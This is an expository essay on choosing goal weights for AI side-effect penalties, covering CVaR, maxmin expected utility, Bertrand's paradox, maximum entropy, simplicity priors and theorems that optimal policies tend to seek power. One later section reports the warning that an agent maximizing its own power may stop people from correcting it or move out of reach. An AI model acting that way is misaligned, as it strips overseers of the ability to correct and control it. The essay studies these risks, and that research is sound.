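Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, averages over only the worst part of a distribution. For losses Lₓ with weights wₓ, and a share t of the total weight, it is

CVaR = min [ σ + (1/t) · Σ wₓ · max( Lₓ − σ, 0 ) ]

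The minimum is over all numbers σ, and the best σ is a threshold that separates the worst share t of the losses from the rest. CVaR is the ordinary average when t is 1 and approaches the largest loss as t approaches 0.

Suppose one shortcut leaves a cabinet in the hallway, causing a loss of 0.2 on goals with 90 percent of the weight. Another shortcut destroys the smoke alarm, causing a loss of 1 on a goal with 5 percent of the weight.

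| Share t | Cabinet in the hallway | Smoke alarm destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (average) | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 or less (worst case) | 0.2 | 1 |

The cabinet is the more serious of the two under the average, but any t below 0.25 reverses the ranking. CVaR still depends on the weights, unlike the worst case.

But changing t cannot correct bad weights. When every state is an equally weighted goal and nothing is discounted, each loss is 0 or 1, and CVaR is the share of states lost divided by t, up to a maximum of 1. At t = 0.6, CVaR is 0.83 for breaking the vase and 1 for gluing the pebble. At t = 0.5 or below, both are 1. No value of t gives breaking the vase the higher CVaR. The weights inferred from the state of the flat gave average losses of 0.44 for the vase and 0.025 for the pebble. With those weights and t = 0.1, CVaR is 1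 for the vase and 0.25 for the pebble.

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, apply CVaR to uncertain reward functions. Their agent maximizes

λ · (average return) + (1 − λ) · (CVaR of the return)

Here CVaR is the average return under the least favorable reward functions, and λ is a second adjustable parameter. One objection to planning purely for the worst case is that it leads to nonsensical caution, such as a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway. The right amount of caution depends on the stakes. A car should treat an unfamiliar object on the road as a hazard, but a vacuuming robot can be less cautious about an unfamiliar pattern on the floor.

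In one test, a factory could replace parts in aging machines at a known typical cost, or do nothing and risk damage that was usually cheap but occasionally very expensive. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 possible reward functions and set t to 0.01. With λ at 1, the agent never replaced anything. With λ at 0, it always replaced parts in the oldest machines and sometimes in middle-aged ones. Values of λ in between lowered the average return slightly but greatly improved the return in the worst 1 percent.

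A second test shows how the reference point affects caution. A demonstrator walked only on white cells, which was some evidence that red cells are bad. An agent that maximized the CVaR of its total return still took a shortcut through a red cell, because white cells might be bad too and the shortcut crossed fewer of them. An agent that maximized the CVaR of its return relative to the demonstrator's avoided red cells completely. A side-effect penalty resembles this relative version because it also makes comparisons against a baseline.

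Linear programming solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the approach to continuous states and actions.

### Arguments for averaging and for caution

The case for averaging is strongest when the weights are reliable probabilities and the agent makes many separate decisions. Suppose a robot runs 1,000 errands, and on each one it can save 1 unit by taking a 1 percent risk of causing someone 10 units of harm. If it always takes the risk, it saves 1,000 units and causes about 100 units of harm, while a robot that plans for the worst case never takes the risk and saves nothing.

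For side-effect penalties, however, the probabilities are often close to guesses. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, give an argument for caution in such cases. They begin with an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg with two urns of 100 balls. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds red and black in unknown proportions. People don't mind which color they bet on, but they prefer the urn with known proportions. No single probability explains this, because red and black would both need a chance below 50 percent in the unknown urn.

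Gilboa and Schmeidler explain the preference by supposing that people consider a whole set of probability distributions and judge each bet by its lowest expected value. They show that a few axioms lead to exactly this rule. Ordinary expected utility requires a preference between two options to stay the same when both are mixed with the same third option. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only if the third option has a constant value. They also assume that a mixture of two equally good options is never worse than either one, because the mixture is a hedge.

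Applied to side effects, their rule takes the worst case over goal distributions, not over single goals. The penalty is the highest average loss under any distribution the designer considers reasonable. Four distributions from earlier examples give these average losses:

| Goal distribution | Breaking the vase | Gluing the pebble |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights over all 200 states | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Half the weight on each object | 0.25 | 0.495 |
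| Pebble places merged | 0.5 | 0 |
| Inferred from the state of the flat | 0.44 | 0.025 |
| **Highest of the four** | **0.5** | **0.99** |

The penalties no longer all equal 1, but the pebble still gets the higher penalty because of the first row. If the designer rejects the distribution in that row as unreasonable, the highest values are 0.5 for the vase and 0.495 for the pebble. The axioms imply that a cautious person's choices reflect some set of distributions, but they don't determine which distributions a designer should include.

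The other rules fit into this framework. Averaging uses a set with one distribution, and the worst case over goals uses every possible distribution over the list. CVaR uses every distribution that raises no goal's weight by more than a factor of 1/t, so a designer who thinks the weights could be wrong by a factor of two has a reason to set t to 0.5.

### Possible goals and actual people

These arguments are about how to act when the robot doesn't know a tenant's goals, not about how to divide harm fairly between people. Two possible goals of one tenant are usually alternatives, so nobody is worse off if the robot ruins one that the tenant turns out not to have. When two tenants each lose something, both losses are real, and whether to give special weight to the worst-off person is a question of fairness.

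*Be Considerate* uses one set of value functions for both. In the doll example each function belongs to a different person, so the worst-case return acts as a fairness rule. For cases where the agent can tell people apart, Alamdari and colleagues offer a separate reward, inspired by John Rawls's idea of judging a society by its worst-off member:

γ · minᵢ αᵢ · Σⱼ P(Vᵢⱼ) · Vᵢⱼ(s′)

Here Vᵢⱼ is the j-th guess about person i, and αᵢ is the caring coefficient for that person. The formula averages over the guesses about each person and then takes the minimum over people.

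The two kinds of worst case can lead to different choices. Suppose a robot must either block a balcony or make noise all night. There is a 10 percent chance that the first tenant's only goal is to use the balcony. The noise is certain to deprive the second tenant of half of what they want.

| Action | Worst loss on any possible goal | Highest expected loss for any person |
|---|---|---|
| Block the balcony | 1 | 0.1 |
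| Make noise | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A robot that guards against the worst loss on any goal makes noise. A robot concerned with the worst-off person blocks the balcony.

Heitzig and Potham even take opposite attitudes to goals and people. Their measure of one person's power favors the more attainable goals, which is the reverse of protecting the weakest one. Across people, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* combines the individual powers I into

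P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

The measure sums over people, and a higher ξ protects those with the least power more. With ξ at 2, reducing one person from 1 bit of power to none outweighs any possible gain for three others who started with 1 bit each. As ξ grows, the measure approaches a rule that depends only on the worst-off person's power.

### Comparing losses on different scales

Averages and worst cases both require losses in comparable units. In another of Alamdari and colleagues' examples, three agents want to reach an exit, and each loses 1 per step. The second agent has a garden on the shortest path and loses 20 if anyone walks through it. With a caring coefficient of 0 for that agent, the acting agent walks through the garden, and with a coefficient of 1 it goes around. With a coefficient of 10, it also builds a fence, at a loss of 50 to itself, which forces the third agent to take a longer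 path. If the second agent had stated its loss as 200, a coefficient of 1 would have had the same effect as the coefficient of 10.

A worst-case rule can be especially sensitive to units. If the fifth person in the corridor counts each step as a loss of 3 instead of 1, the best place for the doll moves from cell 2 to cell 3 under the expected return, and from cell 5 to cell 8 under the worst-case return.

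Reachability and goal-attainment capability avoid arbitrary units because they always lie between 0 and 1. Heitzig and Potham note that this bound rules out "utility monsters", whose unlimited utility would outweigh everyone else's. But it also counts the complete loss of any goal as 1, whether the goal is a working smoke alarm or a pebble in a particular place. An average can reflect the difference in importance through its weights, but a worst-case rule ignores them, so the designer has to multiply each loss by its importance before taking the maximum.

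Another option is to divide each loss by the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes for that goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue that the worst possible outcome is a poor yardstick, because it is what a capable and malicious agent would bring about. The usual worry is about agents that cause harm as a byproduct of some other aim. They measure harm against the baseline value, which people get if no agent acts, and the orthogonal value, which they would get from a very simple course of events that has nothing to do with their preferences. A fraction expresses the idea:

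severity = (baseline value − actual value) / (baseline value − orthogonal value)

Accidentally breaking a vase then has a very low severity, because it barely affects a person's life as a whole, while undoing most of what people have built has a severity close to 1.

Marklund and colleagues define these values for a designer's preferences as a whole. If we apply them to single goals, the result depends on how the designer describes the states. For a tenant who cares only about the vase, the baseline value is 1, and breaking the vase reduces it to 0. If the unrelated course of events picks states uniformly at random, the vase is intact half the time, and the severity of breaking it is 1/(1 − 0.5), or 2. If the description also distinguishes nine shard patterns, the vase is intact only a tenth of the time, and the severity of the same accident falls to 1/(1 − 0.1), or about 1.1.

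## Whether any choice of distribution can be justified

Nearly every penalty so far has depended on how the designer described the flat and which goals they listed. A designer might still hope that some principle identifies one goal distribution as correct, so that the weights don't depend on anyone's opinion.

### Indifference and Bertrand's paradox

The principle of indifference assigns equal probability to possibilities when there is no reason to think one is more likely than another. It is attractive because only unequal weights seem to need a defense. A designer who gives more weight to goals involving the vase than to goals involving the pebble claims to know something about the tenant, and may have no basis for that claim if they have never met the tenant.

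In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed that equal weights also need to be justified. He asked how likely a random chord of a circle (a straight line joining two points on the circle) is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. The answer depends on what one takes to be equally likely.

| What is equally likely | Probability of a long chord |
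|---|---|
| Every pair of endpoints on the circle | 1/3 |
| Every distance from the center to the chord | 1/2 |
| Every position of the chord's midpoint inside the circle | 1/4 |

Goals about continuous quantities have the same problem. Suppose a round vent in the flat can open to any width from 0 to 20 centimeters, and a shortcut would jam it so that it never opens beyond 10. If every width is equally likely to be the goal, the penalty is 0.5. But the tenant may care about airflow, which depends on the area of the opening. Half the width gives a quarter of the area, so if every area is equally likely, the penalty is 0.75. Splitting one state in a finite list into several can change the penalty in a similar way, as with the nine shard patterns.

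One reply is that indifference applies only to the finest division available. Two dice can show 11 different totals, but a total of 7 is more likely than a total of 2 because the equally likely cases are the 36 combinations. This works for dice because each die is physically symmetrical and anyone can check the odds by rolling. Nothing comparable makes tenants' goals equally likely at the level of atoms, where nearly all the weight would go to arrangements of air and dust.

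### What symmetry can and cannot settle

The physicist Edwin Jaynes argued in 1973 that Bertrand's question does have an answer. The question doesn't specify the circle's size or exact position, so the answer should stay the same if the circle is shrunk or moved. Only 1/2 passes this test. A designer following this approach starts by asking which changes to the problem should make no difference.

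Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reasons in a similar way about AI agents whose goals are unknown. A utility function gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1. Tarsney argues that complete ignorance about an agent's utility function justifies assuming that swapping the numbers between outcomes gives an equally likely function, that no region of possible functions has zero probability, and that the agent almost certainly prefers some outcomes to others. Tarsney doesn't assume that the numbers are independent or uniformly distributed, because ignorance doesn't justify either assumption.

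These conditions leave room for very different penalties. Each distribution in the table treats the flat's 200 states alike, and nothing is discounted.

| What the tenant might want | Breaking the vase | Gluing the pebble | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One particular state | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| Independent random rewards | 0.005 | 0.33 | 0.495 |
| Anything except one particular state | 0 | 0 | 0.005 |

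In the last row, a tenant loses something only when stuck in the one state they dislike. (The first and last rows give most utility functions zero probability, but distributions that meet all of Tarsney's conditions can come as close to them as one likes.)

Tarsney uses this contrast between tenants who are hard and easy to please to prove that symmetry can't rank every pair of situations. Suppose there are ten outcomes. In the first situation, an agent can rule out any one outcome and gets one of the other nine at random. In the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/4, leaving 1/12 for each of the others. An agent that likes every outcome except one is certain to get an outcome it likes in the first situation and has an 11/12 chance in the second. An agent that likes only one outcome has a 1/9 chance of getting it in the first situation and a 1/4 chance in the second. Both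 agents are consistent with total ignorance about which outcomes are good.

In the flat, symmetry determines the order of the two penalties, but the order is wrong. If a distribution treats all states alike, the better of any two states has the same expected value as the better of any other two. Gluing the pebble leaves two reachable states, while breaking the vase leaves a hundred, and the best of a hundred is at least as good as the better of any two among them. So no symmetric distribution over these states can penalize breaking the vase more than gluing the pebble. A designer who wants that order has to treat some states differently, and the reason has to come from what people care about.

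A more modest proposal relies only on the symmetries of the world itself. The pebble's places are interchangeable because anyone can move it from any place to any other, but the vase's conditions aren't, because an intact vase can break and a broken one can't be mended. If every goal is a single state, the designer can still choose what share of the weight goes to states with an intact vase, and the penalty for breaking the vase equals that share. The penalty for gluing the pebble is 0.99 whatever share the designer chooses.

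### Maximum entropy

Jaynes also developed a rule for designers who know a little. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its weight:

H = −Σₓ wₓ · log wₓ

The maximum-entropy rule is to choose the most even distribution that fits the known facts. Its advantage is that it adds no information beyond those facts. If there are no known facts, it gives every possible goal equal weight.

Suppose the designer knows only that 90 percent of the weight should go to states with an intact vase. Maximum entropy then gives each of the hundred intact states a weight of 0.009 and each of the hundred broken ones 0.001. The penalty for breaking the vase rises to 0.9, but the penalty for gluing the pebble is still 0.99, because the designer stated no fact about the pebble and the weight remains spread evenly over its possible positions. To lower that penalty, the designer would need to know that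 people don't care where the pebble is and have a way to express this, which a list of single states doesn't provide.

For reward functions with values between 0 and 1, the maximum-entropy distribution assigns every state an independent, uniformly random reward, as in the gridworld tests of attainable utility preservation (AUP). A penalty based on this distribution gives the vase almost no protection.

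Maximum entropy is also subject to Bertrand's paradox. For the jammed vent, maximum entropy gives a penalty of 0.5 if the designer measures width and 0.75 if the designer measures area. Jaynes recognized this problem and proposed measuring entropy relative to a reference distribution that represents complete ignorance. That makes the result independent of the units, but someone has to choose the reference distribution.

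### Simplicity priors

Equal weights are impossible if the list of goals is infinite, because they can't sum to one. The ideal version of AUP, which covered every computable reward function, therefore needed unequal weights. A simplicity prior supplies them by favoring goals that are easy to describe:

w(g) ∝ 2^(−K(g))

Here K(g) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that specifies goal g. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a goal that takes ten more bits to specify gets about a thousandth of the weight.

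Besides the general appeal of simple hypotheses, this prior has the practical advantage of giving little weight to each of many near-duplicate goals. Picking out one of the pebble's hundred places takes about 7 bits, while picking out one of the vase's two conditions takes 1. If a language also uses 1 bit to identify the object, each goal about the vase is 2 bits long and each goal about the pebble is 8. The first row of the table gives the resulting penalties, with the weights scaled to sum to one. The other rows use languages in which one of the objects has a slightly longer name.

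| Language | Breaking the vase | Gluing the pebble |
|---|---|---|
| Equally short names for both objects | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| 3 more bits for the vase | 0.07 | 0.85 |
| 3 more bits for the pebble | 0.46 | 0.09 |

Supporters of simplicity priors can cite the invariance theorem. The lengths of an object's shortest descriptions in any two general-purpose programming languages differ by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between the languages. When a learner uses the prior to predict a long stream of data, the data eventually outweigh this constant. But such data may never be available for a side-effect penalty. Here a difference of 3 bits was enough to reverse the order of the penalties, and a program that translates between real languages is usually far longer than 3 bits.

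The designer could choose ordinary human language, on the theory that people have short words for things they often care about. This is sensible, but it works only to the extent that vocabulary is evidence of human interests. Simplicity by itself isn't evidence that anyone has a goal. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly found that the simplest explanation of someone's behavior can get their goals wrong.

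### Results that hold for most reward functions

A designer could try to avoid choosing a distribution by proving something that holds for nearly all of them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove a theorem of this kind. Their aim is to explain why AI agents might tend to seek power, which they define as the average value an agent can attain across a distribution of reward functions. (They leave out the reward for the current state and scale the result so that it stays finite.)

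In the simplest case, an agent can go left to state A, or go right and then choose between states B and C. It stays in whichever state it reaches. There are six ways to assign the rewards 3, 2 and 1 to the three states. Going left is best in the two where A gets the 3, and going right is best in the other four.

The proof exchanges the rewards of A and B in each assignment that makes left better. The result makes right better, and different assignments always give different results, so right is better at least as often as left. The same argument works for distributions over reward functions. If one state offers a copy of every option available at another, at least as many of the rearranged distributions give it more power than the other state as give it less. This holds for any starting distribution, so it may look like a justification that needs no prior.

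In the flat, however, the theorem favors protecting the pebble over the vase. A hundred states are reachable after the robot breaks the vase and two after it glues the pebble, with one state in common. If all 200 states have different rewards and these are shuffled in every possible way, the tenant is better off with the broken vase in 99 out of every 101 shuffles and with the glued pebble in one. In the remaining one, the shared state is the best available, so the tenant does equally well either way.

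*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the theorem to bound such ratios. If n different swaps each turn a case that favors the smaller set of options into one that favors the larger, and no two of the results are the same, the larger set is favored at least n times as often as the smaller. Here n is 99, with one swap for each other place the pebble could be.

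The word "most" in these results counts every shuffle equally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and add that some shuffles may be more likely than others in practice. Counting shuffles equally makes every state equally likely to receive the highest reward, which is the equal weighting that the theorem seemed to make unnecessary. The count also depends on how the designer describes the flat. If the designer leaves out the pebble, the flat has only two states. Gluing the pebble keeps both and breaking the vase keeps one, so half of the shuffles favor gluing the pebble and none favors breaking the vase.

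If a distribution already treats every state alike, shuffling doesn't change it, so the theorem's result always holds, rather than holding in most cases. This also shows why no symmetric distribution could protect the vase more than the pebble.

Counting how many goals favor an option is also different from averaging losses across goals. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, one route has a higher average attainable value than another (3/4 versus 2/3) but is the best route for only a third of the reward functions. A side-effect penalty normally uses averages, so a result about what most goals favor may not apply to it.

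A much safer conclusion, which needs no counting, is that every distribution gives a penalty of zero or more to an action that only removes options, because no goal becomes easier to attain. Turner and colleagues suggest, for example, that most optimal agents crossing a room would avoid immediately breaking a vase, since this strictly reduces their options. Tarsney calls this relation between sets of options "inclusion" and points out that real choices rarely fit it, because most actions close off some possibilities and open others. The robot in the flat needs weights because it has to compare the loss of a vase with the loss of a pebble, or either loss with the time saved.

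Turner and colleagues also caution that designers' reward functions are not arbitrary, because designers usually try to specify good ones. Bystanders' goals are not randomly shuffled either.

### When the true objective comes later

A different justification starts from the purpose of the penalty. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) describes a game between an agent and its designer. The designer knows the true reward function R, but the agent knows only a probability distribution over what R might be. The designer reveals R at a random time t, and the agent can't learn anything about it before then.

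Once the agent knows R, it should simply follow the best policy for R. If it is in state sₜ at that time, it can expect the attainable value V_R(sₜ) from then on. Its expected total from the beginning is

E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + … + γᵗ⁻¹R(sₜ₋₁) + γᵗ · V_R(sₜ) ]

Before time t, the agent has to behave the same way whatever R is. The average over possible reward functions can therefore move inside each term. Let R̄ be the average reward function and V̄ the average attainable value, both under the agent's actual uncertainty. The total becomes

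E[ R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γᵗ⁻¹R̄(sₜ₋₁) + γᵗ · V̄(sₜ) ]

The early terms represent the agent's best current guess at what the designer wants, and the last term represents its ability to do what the designer turns out to want.

The problem becomes simpler if there is a fixed probability p at each step that the designer reveals R. The agent can then treat the game as an ordinary Markov decision process with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ and the reward

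(1 − p) · R̄(s) + p · V̄(s)

Dividing by 1 − p and subtracting a baseline that the agent can't influence gives

R̄(s) − p/(1 − p) · ( V̄(baseline) − V̄(s) )

This is a task reward minus a side-effect penalty, with β equal to p/(1 − p). Each weight is the probability that its goal is the true one. In this game, a designer can justify equal weights only if they believe every goal is equally likely. Turner and colleagues note that Krakovna and colleagues' future-task method is approximately the special case in which R rewards a single state and every state is equally likely to be the one rewarded.

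The derivation also relates β to when the designer expects to correct the agent. If the designer expects to do so after 100 steps on average, and knows nothing else about the timing, Turner and colleagues recommend the maximum-entropy distribution with that average, which gives p = 0.01 and β = 1/99. Maximum entropy is easier to defend for the timing of correction than for goals, because the game divides time into equal steps.

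Unlike AUP's penalty, the penalty in this formula has no absolute value, so gains cancel losses, and its baseline has no effect on behavior. Turner and colleagues say that they have not derived any existing side-effect penalty as a solution to the game, and that choosing a baseline and a way to count changes remains "more of an art than a science".

### Testing agents against objectives they have not seen

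The game also provides a way to score agents. Turner and colleagues ran AUP with 20 random auxiliary reward functions in two gridworlds. In Options, a box can get stuck in a corner, and in Damage, a person paces across the agent's path. After ten steps, they scored each agent by the reward it had collected under some true objective plus the most it could still collect. The table gives AUP's score minus that of an agent with no penalty.

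| True objective | Options | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random reward functions, average | 15.59 | 1.22 |
| 1,000 random reward functions, median | 10.27 | −0.03 |
| Reach the destination without the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| The exact opposite | −2 | −20 |

The last row shows the value of keeping options open. Once the agent pushes the box into the corner, it can't get it out. If it leaves the box alone, it loses only a little by waiting, because it can still push the box there if the designer turns out to want that.

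AUP did better on 78 percent of the random objectives in Options but only 49 percent in Damage. Turner and colleagues don't know why these results differ. Sparing the person was worth 495 under the objective that included the person and almost nothing under a typical random one. The random rewards ranged from 0 to 1 and the penalty for the side effect was 2, so differences in scale explain only a small part of this gap.

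Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the distribution over true objectives is hard to specify. They regard existing penalties as fairly insensitive to it and hope future theory will clarify this. Their experiment compares a penalty with no penalty, so it doesn't test whether one goal distribution works better than another. The results in Damage suggest that the choice matters a great deal when judging whether an agent has behaved well.

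### Objectives that belong to bystanders

The derivation depends on the objective belonging to the designer. Once the designer reveals it, the agent starts working toward it, so the agent's own abilities are the ones to preserve. A bystander may never tell the agent their goal, and even if they did, the agent might not be working for them.

Suppose the robot locks the flat and keeps the only key. If it will later carry out its designer's wishes, it has lost nothing, since it can open the door at any time. But the tenant can no longer use any of the flat. To account for that loss, V̄ has to measure what the tenant can attain, given how the robot will behave.

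Preserving the agent's power can work against bystanders. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent that maximizes its own ability to pursue goals may stop people from correcting it, or travel so far away that nobody can reach it. One person's power doesn't always reduce another's. In Tarsney's example, several friends order a pizza together, and each would accept any topping another suggested, so each has complete power over the order. But when people want different things and won't give way, one person can be sure of getting their choice only if the others can't prevent it.

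In this game, the expected-value argument can favor taking the dish off the belt in the sushi restaurant, because doing so preserves an option for a designer who might later want it. Taking the dish is wrong because it is for the customer, whose interests aren't part of the designer's objective unless the designer cares about them.

The derivation also averages over objectives one designer might have, not over real losses to several people. If 20 residents share a building, someone has to decide how much one resident's loss counts against another's, and the probabilities in the game don't determine that. The game therefore gives a good reason to use honest probabilities for each person's goals, but no reason to protect bystanders in the first place.

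### Whose goals deserve protection

This suggests that the choice of goal distribution is partly a moral one. Even perfect knowledge of what everyone wants would not determine the weights. A robot that locks the front door takes away a burglar's option of getting into the flat, and hardly anyone would want to penalize it for this, even in neighborhoods where that goal is fairly likely. Only one resident in 200 may need the building's wheelchair ramp, but most people would want the robot to protect it far more strongly than a weight of 0.005 would.

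The moral view also explains why the formal principles all face the same difficulty. They can't assign weights without a description of the world, and choosing a description means deciding which differences count.

Equal weights favor some people over others, just as unequal weights do. In the flat, they favor an imaginary tenant with strong views about pebbles over a real one who likes the vase. Heitzig and Potham's neutrality axiom, which makes every goal on the list count the same, favors people with more of their goals on the list. People disagree about morality, and a designer has no special authority to decide whose goals matter. That is a good reason to consult the people affected, but it applies as much to a designer who picks equal weights to keep their own tastes out as to one who picks unequal weights.

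Another objection is that moral judgment doesn't produce exact numbers, but it can still rule out some distributions. A designer who can't say whether the vase should count twice or ten times as much as the pebble can still reject every distribution that makes gluing the pebble worse than breaking the vase. That may be enough in practice, because the robot would take the same route under many different weights.

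### Can a penalty be neutral about values?

Researchers have debated whether a side-effect penalty needs any information about human values. On AXRP, Krakovna called work on side effects a "minimalistic" form of value alignment, because a few general rules about what people don't want may be easier to capture than everything they do want. But she and Shah doubt that a useful penalty can be neutral about values.

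Any two of Shah's three aims (independence from human values, safety from every catastrophe, and usefulness) are much easier to achieve than all three. For example, if an agent can get a reward of at most 1 from its task, a penalty of 2 for taking any action is independent of human values and prevents the agent from causing a catastrophe, but the agent is useless because it never acts. Shah also imagined a world in which people valued human superiority at board games above almost everything else, so a program that beat the human champion at Go would be a catastrophe. A penalty with no information about values would have to treat the program the same way in that world and in ours.

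One reply was that people's goals aren't like that, and that people can recover from losing a game. This is plausible, but it is a claim about human values. Another participant answered that some people might hold a similar goal, such as never causing a single instance of extreme suffering.

Turner originally listed independence from human values among the requirements for a good penalty. One reason was that a penalty based on learned values might fail together with the task reward. Another was that designers who could build a robust measure of harm to human values could reverse its sign and have an agent pursue those values directly, which would solve the larger problem. Turner no longer endorses that list as a way to grade penalties.

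Turner later held that whether an action matters to people depends on their goals, but that a penalty can just discourage the agent from changing its own power. If catastrophes happen mainly because agents gain power at other people's expense, such a penalty would protect people without any information about who they are or what they want. This fits Turner's hope that an agent able to pursue random goals will stay able to pursue the right one, though Turner's dissertation doesn't claim to provide a reliable way to stop AI agents from seeking power.

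The two positions are closer than they look, because each is strongest for different harms. Turner's argument is persuasive for taking over a city's electricity supply, which would set back almost any goal the residents might have, so very different distributions would all give it a large penalty. The argument is much less persuasive for the vase or the bucket of water. These matter to few goals, so whether the penalty meaningfully protects them depends on how much weight the distribution gives those goals.

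Even a penalty on power requires choosing a distribution over goals. Turner and colleagues point out that their measure of power depends on this choice. If all the weight is on reaching a particular dead end, an agent stuck there has as much power as possible by this measure. Their approach therefore relies on the assumption that the choice won't matter much for the largest harms.

*Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification* defines neutrality more narrowly, calling an optimization process neutral if it doesn't systematically help some objectives in a chosen set more than others. The post notes the similarity to AUP, which also measures effects relative to a set of objectives. A designer can test for this kind of neutrality only after choosing the set. For example, a robot could be neutral among goals for the pebble's hundred places even if the set contains no goal that involves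 the smoke alarm.
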